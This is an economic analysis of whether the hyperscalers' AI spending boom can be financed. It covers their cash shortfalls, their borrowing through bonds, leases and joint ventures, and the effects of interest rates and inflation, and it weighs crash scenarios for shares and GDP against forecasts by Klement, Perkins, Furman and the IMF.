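Amazon needs more outside money, but it also has a choice about how much to spend. If its operating cash flow grows by another 29%, it will reach $217 billion, slightly more than Amazon spent on property and equipment in the past year. So Amazon could bring its free cash flow back above zero within about a year by holding its spending steady. But Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that Amazon would spend significantly more in 2027 and could afford it, according to 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

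Jassy's confidence rests on Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, whose sales he expects to grow 40% in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That would add about $177 billion to the current pace of $184 billion a year. At the business's third-quarter operating margin of 39%, the extra sales would produce about $68 billion a year in operating profit, enough to close the present gap but perhaps not the gap that the higher spending will create.

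Meta's shortfall is small, but a year earlier it had $10.6 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter. It plans to create a new class of shares to help pay for AI, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It may also need cash for a legal penalty. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over a privacy scandal, which is about 75% of its operating cash flow for one quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

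These companies are less free to stop spending than their cash flows suggest, because they have committed to purchases years ahead. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about six years of operating cash flow at the current rate. Alphabet would find it much harder to cut spending it has already promised to suppliers than to cancel a project it hasn't started.

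Other companies have to borrow or find new investors to keep building. 董 reported that Dario Perkins of TS Lombard counts Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies among the industry's weakest parts. Oracle, the only hyperscaler on his list, does much of its building for OpenAI, a customer that itself depends on investors' money.

### Four ways to borrow

The simplest method is to sell ordinary bonds. According to Montgomery, hyperscalers sold $194 billion of them between January and 9 July 2026 and accounted for a record 9% of new US investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. Their gross leverage, which usually means debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, doubled in six months from 0.9 to 1.8. That level is still moderate, because a company with leverage of 1.8 could in principle repay all its debt with less than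 two years of those earnings.

Perkins expects AI companies to sell $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers would have sold about $370 billion in 2026 if they had kept up their first-half pace all year, so their part of the forecast is only a small increase on that pace.

Estimates of AI's share of the bond market depend heavily on which companies count as AI borrowers. Montgomery estimates it at 18% of new investment-grade bonds in the first half of 2026, up from 1% in 2024. IEEE ComSoc cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 49% for 2026 so far, which probably includes many more chipmakers, power companies and data-centre developers.

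Leases are harder to see. Agreeing to rent a data centre for many years is much like taking on debt, but the lease normally goes on a company's balance sheet only when the company gets the use of the building. Until then, investors have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. Perkins estimates the whole industry's hidden liabilities at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. He compares them with the "teaser rates" on American mortgages before 2008, which started low and then jumped. While a data centre is under construction, its owner records no depreciation and its future tenant records no rent. Both costs begin when it opens, so he thinks an AI company's finances could look completely different within twelve months.

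A joint venture can keep debt off a balance sheet for longer. Perkins' example is Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, which 董 describes. The deal works like this:

1. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and together they formed a new company called Beignet.
2. Beignet borrowed $27 billion to pay for the building and its equipment.
3. Meta promised to rent the data centre for 20 years, which gives lenders confidence that Beignet can repay them.
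4. The 20 years consist of five four-year leases, so Meta records only a small part of the obligation.

The joint venture mainly lets Meta build more while reporting less debt. Meta didn't need it to survive, since its businesses produce more than $27 billion of cash in a single quarter. An investor who wants to know how much Meta owes should probably add most of the venture's $27 billion to Meta's reported debt.

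The riskiest loans go to smaller cloud companies, which investors call neoclouds. They buy chips and rent them to AI labs and other technology companies. They have no income from a search engine or online shop to support them if rents fall. CoreWeave, the best known, has paid up to 15% interest on some of its borrowing, according to Perkins.

He expects AI companies other than the hyperscalers to owe about $545 billion in bonds, $920 billion to banks and $650 billion to private lenders by the end of 2027. The hyperscalers' borrowing brings the total to about $2.9 trillion. He assumes that a quarter of this is at risk, that 35% of the at-risk debt defaults between 2028 and 2030, and that lenders recover between 25% and 50% of the defaulted debt. About $254 billion would then default, and lenders would lose between $125 billion and $190 billion. Perkins thinks the financial system could absorb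 that. But the figure of a quarter is his guess, and the losses would double if half the debt were at risk.

Suppliers are lending too. Nvidia lends customers money to buy its chips, and Broadcom, another chip designer, agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. If a customer fails, the supplier loses both the loan and the future sales.

Lenders who spread their money over many deals may also be less safe than they think. The investment firm Ares, which IEEE ComSoc quotes, examined more than 100 digital infrastructure loans from the past year and traced all of the risk to eight companies: Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

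### What inflation adds to the cost

Inflation was probably one reason Klement changed his mind in October. It raises the cost of building data centres and of borrowing money. The effect on building costs gets less attention but is probably larger.

American importers paid 20% more for computers, computer accessories and chips in August than a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that higher memory and storage costs were part of the company's capital spending (陆涵之, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). If equipment accounts for 60% to 80% of the cost of a data centre, a 20% rise in equipment prices increases the total cost by 12% to 16%. Roughly $85 billion to $110 billion of the $800 billion that the hyperscalers are spending in 2026 would then pay for higher prices rather than more computers.

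That is about equal to the group's entire cash shortfall, so at the previous year's prices the hyperscalers could have bought roughly the same equipment out of their own income. The estimate is rough, because large buyers negotiate their own prices and often fix them in advance, but it suggests that the AI boom has used up the companies' cash partly by driving up the price of the equipment they buy.

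Energy costs have risen too, but they affect the hyperscalers less. By Clapham's figures, electricity and all other running costs make up only about a fifth of a data centre's yearly cost. If these running costs rose by 20%, the total would rise by about 4%.

Energy matters more through its effect on interest rates. Rising energy costs were one reason the Fed and the European Central Bank raised rates in September, Reuters reported, and ten-year US government bonds were yielding almost 5% that month. The Fed left its rate unchanged on 28 October, though a governor and a regional bank president dissented, according to a Fortune headline shown beside Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said its "monetary medicine" was starting to work, which suggests he was in no hurry to raise rates again. On 6 December, three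 days before the next decision, the Fed's rate was therefore still at the level set in September.

The Fed sets the rate for very short loans, while the hyperscalers sell many bonds that last ten years or more, so its decisions affect them only indirectly. Yields on those bonds depend on what investors expect from inflation and the Fed over the coming years, and on how many bonds are for sale. According to Société Générale, yields were still up one percentage point on the year in November, so the Fed's pause in October had not reversed the rise.

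AI companies' borrowing may itself be pushing yields up. In a post, IEEE ComSoc describes a loop in which AI companies sell more bonds, investors demand higher yields to buy them, and the US government has to borrow more to cover its own rising interest payments. IEEE ComSoc's claim that this continues until AI crashes is too strong, because higher yields also attract buyers and some borrowers wait when yields rise. But the first steps are plausible, and they would make borrowing more expensive for companies outside AI.

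Dhaval Joshi, a strategist formerly at BCA Research, is more worried about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. He told Lichtenberg that a sharp rise in them could end the series of AI bubbles, because investors would leave risky assets instead of moving on to the next fashionable one. If yields and inflation rise together, real rates may hardly change. A company that has already borrowed at a fixed rate gains from inflation, since it repays in dollars that are worth less. The hyperscalers probably gain less than most borrowers, because competition has been pushing AI prices down while equipment costs rise.

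### What another percentage point would cost

If the hyperscalers sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, as Perkins expects, and pay one percentage point more interest than before, the extra interest comes to $4 billion a year, or 0.6% of their 2026 operating cash flow. If they borrowed the same amount every year for five years at the higher rate, the extra interest would reach $20 billion a year, still less than 3% of that cash flow. By comparison, a 1% rise in equipment prices would cost them about $5 billion to $6 billion in 2026 alone.

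So Klement's claim that the hyperscalers can hardly bear their borrowing costs is wrong if it refers to their interest bills. His forecast could still come true if higher rates hurt the boom in another way, such as by deterring lenders.

Lenders have become somewhat more nervous about hyperscalers' debt. They can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap. By July, five-year swaps on hyperscalers' debt cost about 0.75% of the amount insured per year, according to figures from the investment firm Apollo that Montgomery cites. That was more than half a percentage point higher than at the start of 2025 and about 0.2 points higher than in the 2022 bear market. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40% after a default, a price of 0.75% covers a default risk of about 1.25% a year.

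The price of this insurance is usually close to the credit spread, the extra yield a company pays over government bonds of the same maturity. With government bonds yielding 5%, a hyperscaler would then pay about 5.75%. Lenders who charge a company so little extra are unlikely to stop lending to it soon.

Without new loans or share sales, the hyperscalers could still build a great deal. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects capex to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut's article on Meta. If the hyperscalers' operating cash flow grew by 20%, it would reach about $850 billion. That would be $350 billion less than the forecast capex, a gap close to the $400 billion of bonds that Perkins expects. If they spent only their operating cash flow, they could increase capex by up to about 8% in 2027, instead of about 50%.

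This counts against Klement's view that expensive debt will make the hyperscalers cut their spending. On these numbers, their spending would still grow, though much more slowly, even if lenders refused them entirely. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, since the companies would also have to end dividends and find the cash to repay old bonds, and their income might grow more slowly if the AI labs ran short of money. The result better supports Perkins, who thinks slower growth is enough to cause a crash.

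Higher rates are much more dangerous for neoclouds. Clapham's $50 billion data centre costs about $12.3 billion a year if the owner borrows half the money at 7%. If a neocloud borrowed 90% of it at 15%, its annual interest would be $6.75 billion instead of $1.75 billion, and the total cost would rise to about $17.3 billion. It would need 40% more revenue than the first owner to break even, while selling much the same computing power. This is an extreme case, since CoreWeave doesn't pay 15% on all its debt, but a neocloud in a similar position couldn't survive a fall in rents for long.

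Higher rates can also hurt shareholders even if no company misses a payment. Shares are a claim on future profits, and when safe bonds pay more, investors pay less for profits that are years away. A standard formula for a share's value is *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's payout, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand and *g* is the yearly growth of payouts. If *r* is 9% and *g* is 4%, the share is worth 20 times the payout. If *r* rises to 10%, that falls to 16.7 times, a loss of 17%.

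For Alphabet, which was worth about $3.5 trillion at the end of March, a 17% fall would be nearly $600 billion. The same one-percentage-point rise in yields would add $4 billion a year to the combined interest bills of all five hyperscalers. Higher yields therefore threaten share prices far more than they threaten the companies' ability to pay. Some of this loss has probably happened already, because yields rose and the market's P/E fell during 2026.

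### If they stop spending

The largest companies can restore their free cash flow by building less, which is the strongest reason to trust their debt. Alphabet would have had slightly positive free cash flow in the third quarter if it had spent 20% less on capex. Amazon would have roughly broken even over the year with the same cut, and Meta would have needed to cut only 6%. For the five companies together, a cut of about 12% would eliminate the shortfall in 2026, and they would still spend over $700 billion, far more than in 2025.

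Lenders can take comfort from this because Alphabet can repay them out of its advertising revenue even if the data centres earn a poor return. Many of the telecom companies that built networks in the dot-com boom had no such income when demand fell short of expectations, so their lenders lost money along with their shareholders.

Shareholders have given mixed signals about whether they want the hyperscalers to slow their spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in late trading after its results, a loss of over $280 billion, and the technology analyst Luke Lango blamed its "how do we pay for it" problem. But Google Search revenue grew 12% instead of the 15% analysts expected, which gave investors another reason to sell. Meta's shares rose 5% on the day it reported negative free cash flow. Microsoft's rose more than 2% after it reported capex $5.5 billion below analysts' expectations,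 though it also beat forecasts for revenue and profit.

The 12% cut that would balance the group's books would take $93 billion a year from suppliers such as chipmakers and builders. If AI chips make up 40% of the cost of a data centre, as Klement estimates, chip sales would fall by about $37 billion. Even without a cut, suppliers could miss the growth they are planning for. If capex stayed at $800 billion in 2027 instead of rising to $1.2 trillion, they would receive $400 billion less than Otto expects.

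Orders could fall further than the hyperscalers' actual needs, because customers that ordered extra while chips were scarce would use those up first. Perkins warns that this could turn the present shortage into a severe glut.

A spending cut would probably hurt chipmakers first. The share of Microsoft's capex that goes on short-lived equipment such as chips has risen from half to about three quarters in a year, 财联社 reported. A company can postpone an order for chips much more easily than abandon a half-finished building. Nvidia would then lose sales just as some of the customers it has lent money to were struggling to repay.

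## What would a cut in AI spending do to the economy and to shares?

A cut in AI spending would probably lower share prices a lot but, at least at first, hurt the American economy only a little, because most of the money spent on data centres pays for imports. Klement overstates the danger when he argues that the US depends so heavily on technology investment that even a small cut would bring on a recession. But if shares fell as far as he forecasts, households would be much poorer, and their lower spending could by itself cause a mild recession.

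### Klement's three endings

In a June 2026 column in The Jakarta Post, Klement modelled three ways the boom could end. The column covers all US investment in technology equipment and software, about $1.5 trillion in 2025, which is a broader measure than the hyperscalers' capex.

| Ending | Fall in US technology investment | Fall in US shares | Fall in European shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild correction | 4.5% | About 15% | More than 20% |
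| Recession | 6% | More than 20% | More than 30% |
| Repeat of the dot-com bust | 18.6% over two years, as after 2000 | Could exceed 50% | Could exceed 50% |

Klement bases the sizes of the spending cuts on past technology booms. He found that technology investment dropped 5% after the "cybernetics" boom ended in 1962, and again after the speculative "Go-Go" years on the stock market faded in 1969. It dropped 18.6% after the dot-com boom. He concludes that every technology boom since the Second World War has led to a fall in investment, which is true of his examples, but he has only three.

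The same history is weaker evidence for his claim about recessions. The US had recessions in 1970 and 2001, but none between early 1961 and the end of 1969. So one of the two 5% drops happened without a recession, although share prices fell sharply in 1962. Klement could fairly reply that technology was a much smaller part of the economy then.

The models also look more precise than they can be. Cuts of 4.5% and 6% differ by about $22 billion a year, yet in the column the smaller cut leads to an ordinary correction and the larger one to a recession and a bear market. Microsoft alone spent $5.5 billion less than analysts expected in the third quarter, or $22 billion at a yearly rate, and its shares rose.

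Klement had been gloomier a few weeks earlier, and he didn't explain the change. In the Financial Times, he wrote that a drop of 4 to 6% would quickly cause a recession and probably a bear market on both sides of the Atlantic. In the later column, he wrote that a 5% drop would push the US, the UK and the eurozone only "dangerously close to recession", and that a 4.5% drop would leave American shares well short of a bear market.

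His October target of 5,000, a fall of 35%, lies between the recession and the repeat of the dot-com bust. If losses rise in a straight line from 20% to 50% as the cut grows from 6% to 18.6%, a 35% fall goes with a cut of about 12%, or $185 billion a year. This is only an illustration, because Klement wrote "more than 20%" and gave no upper limit. But it suggests that a fall to 5,000 would require a considerably larger cut than the small one he usually warns about. Even if lenders refused them entirely, the hyperscalers could increase their capex slightly in 2027, so a cut this large would have to be mostly their own choice.

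### How a small cut could cause a large fall

The damage would start with the companies that sell chips, servers and power equipment. When a hyperscaler cancels an order, its supplier loses the revenue immediately but still has to pay for its factories and engineers, so profit falls by a larger percentage than sales.

Suppliers' shares would fall much more than the lost orders can explain. If TS Lombard is right that a 30% fall in the S&P 500 would cost shareholders about $20 trillion, Klement's mild correction would cost them about $10 trillion. The cut in investment that triggers it is less than $70 billion, so shareholders would lose roughly $150 for every dollar that companies stopped spending.

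This makes sense only because share prices depend on expected growth. One analyst forecasts that the hyperscalers' capex will rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If capex fell by 4.5% instead, suppliers would receive 36% less than forecast, and investors would have to lower their estimates for every later year. Investors who already expect a slowdown would be less shocked, so the size of the fall in share prices depends a lot on how optimistic investors are beforehand.

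Investors who have borrowed to buy shares then spread the losses to other shares. Suppose a fund owns $200 of shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, and its lender insists that the debt not exceed half the value of the shares. A 15% fall leaves it with $170 of shares and $100 of debt. To get back within the limit, it has to sell $30 of shares and use the money to repay part of the loan. It will often sell whatever is easiest to sell, including shares that have nothing to do with AI. Klement expects American investors to do a lot of this forced selling, which is one reason he looks for safer investments in Europe.

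In the last step, people who have lost money on shares spend less, so companies outside technology also earn less and their share prices fall again. If a technology correction turns into a general bear market, it does so at this point.

### Would European shares fall further?

Klement predicts a bigger fall in Europe than in the US, even though the crash would start with American companies. He argues that frightened investors bring their money home. Americans own a lot of European shares and would sell them to buy safer assets. Europeans would sell American shares too, but he thinks more money would leave Europe than return to it. He also expects the eurozone's economy to take longer to recover.

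Perkins of TS Lombard predicts nearly the opposite. In his report, which 董 summarised, he argues that the boom has hurt Europe by raising inflation and interest rates while giving it few of the profits, so the end of the boom may come as a relief. Unlike the dot-com boom, which included many European companies, this one is concentrated in the US and Asia. He also thinks investors would move money out of dollars into euros, yen and perhaps pounds, because the trouble would begin in the American financial system.

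The dollar is a good test of the two views. If Americans brought home so much money that European shares fell further than American ones, the dollar would probably rise. Perkins expects it to fall, and it also falls in the worst AI scenario from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The dollar could still fall if foreigners sold American assets faster than Americans sold foreign ones, but some of the foreigners' money would then go into European shares.

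Klement's October targets don't fit his June explanation very well either. He now expects the S&P 500 to fall slightly more than the STOXX 600, by 35% against just over 30%. Perkins has the better argument about the months after the first panic, but Klement may well be right that Europe would offer little protection during it, since euro-area and American shares have usually fallen together.

### How much growth comes from AI?

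Klement's economic argument starts from his calculation in the spring that technology investment explained 93% of growth in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) over the previous four quarters. The share was barely 60% at the peak of the dot-com boom. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, had calculated almost the same share, 92%, for the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

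Figures like these are gross contributions, which include spending on imports. Suppose a country produces $1,000 of goods and services in one year and $1,020 in the next. Its companies raise their spending on data centres by $10, of which $7.50 buys imported chips and servers. The gross contribution of data centres is $10 out of $20, or half of growth. But GDP counts only what the country produces, so statisticians subtract the imports. The import-adjusted contribution is $2.50, or an eighth of growth. If the companies later cut the same $10, GDP loses only $2.50, and foreign suppliers lose the other $7.50.

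Pablo Duarte, an economist at the research institute of the German fund company Flossbach von Storch, made this adjustment with official data in *How Much Does US Growth Depend on AI Investment?* US GDP was 2.1% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Duarte split that growth as follows.

| What counts as AI investment | Gross contribution | After subtracting hardware imports |
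|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | 0.70 points | 0.14 points |
| The same plus research, data-centre construction, power and communications | 0.94 points | 0.38 points |

Duarte thinks the true figure lies between the two columns. Even his largest gross figure, 45% of growth, is less than half of Klement's 93%. Klement's four quarters probably ended three months earlier than Duarte's, and any share of growth varies widely when growth is slow, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

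In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) also reached a much lower estimate once he allowed for imports. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the real economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its old trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, ranging from about 90% for computers to 10% for construction, and estimated that the boom had raised GDP by 0.3%.

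Redwood of Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, Ma reported. Furman's estimate is smaller, because his 0.3% is the total gain since the boom took off in mid-2024. Klement's 93% would imply close to two percentage points of growth a year, far more than either estimate.

A gross contribution also doesn't account for what the economy would have done without the boom. Furman said in 2025 that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that extra growth in other industries might have made up about half of the loss. Data available by November 2026 gave some evidence for this. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction had fallen 22% in a year. Some of those projects could restart if AI companies stopped competing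 for builders, power and loans.

### What a 5% cut would do

Klement estimates that a 5% drop in technology investment would lower GDP in the US, the UK and the eurozone by up to one percentage point in the following year. The cut itself is much too small to cause this directly, since $75 billion is only a little over 0.2% of US GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

The loss of growth would be larger than the cut itself, because technology investment would also stop adding to GDP. On Duarte's gross figures, the US would lose the 0.70 points of growth it has been getting from this investment and another 0.24 points from the fall in spending. The total, 0.94 points, is very close to Klement's one point. But about a third of hardware and software spending is matched by imports. After subtracting them, the two losses are 0.14 and 0.16 points, or 0.3 in total. Klement's model may include knock-on effects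 that this sum omits, but the close match with the gross figure suggests that his estimate leaves out imports.

Redwood's forecast makes the disagreement clearer. She expects AI investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, from around $1 trillion. That $100 billion cut would be roughly 5 to 7% of all US technology investment, about the same size as the cut in Klement's articles. She thinks it would take 0.1% off GDP. If three quarters of the $100 billion would have gone on imports, American producers would lose $25 billion, which is just under 0.1% of GDP. The slowdown in 2027 would already have removed the 0.3 percentage points that AI investment had been adding to growth.

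Foreign suppliers would bear much of the loss. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about three percentage points lower in Taiwan and one point lower in South Korea, with more damage in 2028. Some countries' exports could fall a long way because they have risen so quickly. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) reports that South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth.

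Imports would soften the effect of a cut in AI spending on American GDP much more than its effect on American shares. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan counts mostly as an import, so buying fewer such chips would directly reduce GDP only a little. But Nvidia would lose the profit on those chips, and it is one of the largest companies in the S&P 500. So Klement can be wrong about the direct effect on the economy and still be right that a cut would hit the index hard.

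### When shareholders spend less

Falling share prices are the more serious threat to the economy. Households spend less when they lose wealth. Economists measure this "wealth effect" as the number of cents by which yearly spending changes for each dollar change in wealth.

Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, cites a Banque de France estimate that households spend 2.7 cents more for each dollar their shares gain. On that estimate, rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. Consumption would therefore slow noticeably even if shares just stopped rising.

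Chinn calculated that if the market didn't recover from its losses by the end of 2026, growth would slow but stay positive. The calculation assumed a loss of about $3 trillion, which would reduce spending by $81 billion at 2.7 cents per dollar lost. The crash Klement forecasts would be several times larger, so Chinn's result is reassuring only for a small fall.

Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, assumed that a 25% fall in shares would cost American households $10 trillion and that they would spend 2 cents less for each dollar lost. Scaled to a 35% fall, their loss would be about $14 trillion. Perkins puts the loss from a 30% fall at $20 trillion, which scales to $23.3 trillion at 35%, but this includes shares that foreigners own.

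| Fall in shares | Wealth lost | Spending lost per dollar | Spending lost in a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinn's case | $3tn | 2.7 cents | $81bn | 0.3% |
| 35%, Bivens' figures | $14tn | 2 cents | $280bn | 0.9% |
| 35%, Bivens' wealth and the higher rate | $14tn | 2.7 cents | $380bn | 1.2% |
| 35%, Perkins' wealth and the higher rate | $23.3tn | 2.7 cents | $630bn | 2.0% |

The last row is too high for American households, since they don't own the whole market. The middle rows may be a little low, because share prices have probably risen since Bivens made his estimate. Redwood's figures point to the lower end. She thinks a fall to about 6,500 would cost around 0.4% of GDP, so a fall twice as large might cost 0.8%.

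Mitra and Rapach (2026), two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tested almost exactly the fall Klement predicts. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* models drops of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projects falls in consumption that are large by historical standards, with "important business-cycle implications". It also finds that households now respond more strongly to share prices, so estimates from older data may be too low.

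American households have little room to absorb a loss without spending less. Duarte found that they save 2.7% of their disposable income, down from an average of 5.2% between 2000 and 2019, and higher share prices are one likely reason. A household with $100,000 a year after tax would have to spend about $2,500 less to return to the old average. If every household did that within a year, consumption would be around 2.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, which would cancel a year of its recent growth. That loss would be bigger than in any row of the table except the last, though people usually adjust more slowly.

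### How bad would the downturn be?

Furman used the Fed's model to estimate the effect of a full reversal of the boom, in which the extra data-centre spending stops and the gains in AI shares disappear. The spending and share gains have together raised GDP by about 0.6%, twice the effect of the data centres alone. Losing both would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but stresses that it comes from a single model. In that model, a bust does about as much harm as the boom did good, but faster. Real busts can be worse, because frightened lenders and employers pull back in ways they don't reverse in good times. Chinn similarly argues that disorderly markets create uncertainty, which itself lowers spending.

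The IMF describes a more harmful outcome in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, which lists an AI bust among the risks. In this scenario, investors become disappointed with AI's productivity and profits, companies cut their investment heavily and share prices plunge. By 2028 US output is 1.8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and world output 1.1% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). The IMF called it a scenario rather than a forecast and gave no odds.

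Perkins estimates almost the same loss, about 2% of GDP. He assumes that the whole boom reverses in 2028, when technology capex will have risen by about three percentage points of GDP since 2023. That is more than twice the extra spending Furman studied in 2026, which explains a good part of the gap between their estimates. A later bust would also do more damage, since more of the economy would depend on the boom by then. If Klement is right that the crash comes in 2027, the recession should be milder than the one Perkins describes.

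| Forecaster | What happens | Effect on US GDP | Recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data-centre boom and AI share gains reverse | Growth 0.5 points lower, then 0.25 points lower | No |
| Redwood | AI investment slows in 2027 and falls 10% in 2028; shares fall | About 0.8% in all, over two years | No |
| Klement, June | Technology investment falls 5% | Up to 1 point in a year | Close to one |
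| Klement, June | Technology investment falls 6% | | Likely |
| IMF scenario | Investment falls heavily and shares plunge | 1.8% lower by 2028 | |
| Perkins | The whole boom reverses from early 2028 | About 2% lower | A mild one |

A loss of 2% would be subtracted from the growth the economy would otherwise have had. The IMF expects the US to grow 2.3% in 2027, even though it assumes that AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If the entire loss came in that one year, growth would be about 0.3%, and output would probably shrink for a few months, which is roughly what economists mean by a mild recession. Spread over two years, the same loss might only slow growth. In October 2025, Oxford Economics estimated that a technology downturn would cut US growth to 0.8%, which it called "flirting with recession" (Fortune, 2025).

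Klement's crash would probably do about as much harm as the IMF's scenario. A 35% fall in shares would reduce GDP by perhaps 0.8 to 1.5% through the wealth effect, and the cut in investment would directly reduce it by a few tenths of a percent more. A recession is therefore plausible if shares fall as he predicts. It's much less plausible that a 5% cut in investment would cause a recession that then drags shares down. This weakens the forecast somewhat, because in his June column the recession is part of the reason shares fall so far.

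Jobs would probably follow the same pattern. Perkins estimates that building data centres has created about 500,000 jobs and will have created 800,000 by the end of 2027. If all those jobs disappeared, unemployment would rise by half a percentage point, not counting the effects of any loss of confidence elsewhere. He is more worried that companies would replace staff with AI in response to a downturn, just as many used internet technology to automate during the 2009 recession rather than in the boom before it. Output could then recover while employment stayed low.

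### Why 2008 was different

Neither Redwood nor Perkins expects a collapse like the one in 2008. Redwood doesn't mainly because she thinks the spending would shrink gradually. She also expects AI running in existing data centres to raise American productivity by about 1% a year for several years, which would offset some of the lost investment.

Perkins relies more on who would lose the money. He expects shareholders to lose about $20 trillion and lenders between $125 billion and $190 billion, less than 1% as much. A shareholder who has not borrowed can lose half his savings without owing anyone anything. In 2008 the losses fell on lenders that had themselves borrowed heavily, which are much more fragile. If a bank has made $100 of loans with $10 of its own capital, losses of 10% on the loans wipe it out, and the people and banks that lent to it start to worry about their own money.

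Perkins also points out that private debt has grown by less than 10 percentage points of GDP in this boom, far less than before 2008 and closer to the increase in the late 1980s. He expects interest-rate cuts to work well, because high rates have held back poorer households, home buyers and purchases of durable goods such as cars. After the dot-com bust, lower rates produced a housing boom, though that boom ended in the 2008 financial crisis.

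Official bodies are more worried about the financial system, though they don't predict another 2008 either. The IMF's October stability report lists AI companies' high valuations and growing debts among the reasons risks are elevated. A correction could spread through companies' financing of one another and through investors' holdings, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). In January, IMF staff estimated that US shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, but the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) still warned that a fall in technology shares could substantially harm world growth.

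The IMF is particularly concerned about borrowing. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its October warning that "growing leverage could be a catalyst for such a correction." The IMF meant both the hyperscalers' debts and the money that investors borrow to buy AI shares. The Bank of England had also found a sharp rise in borrowing to buy shares by July. Such borrowing is the main exception to the rule that shareholders bear the losses when shares fall, because a fund that has borrowed can fail and leave its lender with a loss.

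The IMF also examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies finance one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. That revenue is about twice the debt, but it also has to cover electricity, staff and new chips. If one large AI lab could no longer pay, several of these loans would lose value at the same time.

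Banks are exposed to this risk through their own loans to AI companies and through their loans to private credit funds. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a market in which banks, private credit funds and investors in bundled loans all supply the debt, through structures that make it hard to see who owes what. Perkins expects AI companies outside the hyperscalers to owe about $2.1 trillion by the end of 2027, including $920 billion to banks. If banks took the same share of his estimated losses as of the debt, they would lose roughly $55 billion to $80 billion over three years. Those losses would be painful but spread over many banks. The estimate leaves out bank loans to private credit funds, which could add to the losses.

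Inflation could also limit the Fed's help more than Perkins assumes. He expects a crash to lower demand, prices and long-term interest rates, so that the Fed can cut its rate freely. But the Fed raised rates in September partly because of energy costs, and the IMF assumes in its forecasts that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume only by March 2027. If energy prices were still pushing inflation up when shares crashed, the Fed would have to choose between supporting the economy and controlling prices, and it might cut rates later and by less than shareholders hoped.

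## Can the crash be timed?

Klement expected a crash in October but told clients to stay invested until the S&P 500 fell below its 200-day moving average, and then to turn fully defensive. The index fell below that average on 17 November, six weeks after his note. Rules like this one have protected investors in long bear markets but have also produced many false alarms. Much less evidence supports forecasts of the year in which a bubble will burst, which Klement also makes.

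### How the rule works

Each day the newest closing price enters the moving average and the oldest drops out. A five-day average shows why the signal comes late. Suppose an index closes at 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, so its average is 104. The next day it falls to 106, which is still above the new average of 105.2. A day later it closes at 104, below the average of 105.6, which gives the first sell signal. By then the index has lost 3.7% from its high.

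The delay is much longer with a 200-day average. When the index rises steadily, the average is roughly where the index stood 100 trading days, or nearly five months, earlier. If the index has been climbing by 1% a month, it has to drop about 5% before it touches the average. The loss can be bigger in a sudden crash. The S&P 500 peaked on 19 February 2020 and first closed below its 200-day average on 27 February, when it was already down 12%.

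An investor accepts this delay to avoid selling on small dips. Someone who sold after every 2% fall would trade constantly and miss a lot of the gains in between.

Klement's October advice, as 卞 reported it, covers only when to sell. Under the usual version of the rule, the investor also buys back when the index closes above its average again. An investor who sells in time but never buys back can end up poorer than one who held through the crash.

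### The November sell-off

The index drifted lower after its record on 6 October, with a sharp fall of 4.36% on 5 November, according to *The S&P 500 Is Having the Longest Losing Streak Since February 2020* (Ehsan, 2026). It had recovered most of that loss by 11 November, but then fell for seven trading days in a row.

| Date | S&P 500 close | Change on the day | Distance below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
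| 6 October | 7,818.93 | | |
| 11 November | 7,619.38 | | 2.6% |
| 16 November | 7,416.59 | −1.9% | 5.1% |
| 17 November | 7,340.53 | −1.0% | 6.1% |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | −2.0% | 8.2% |
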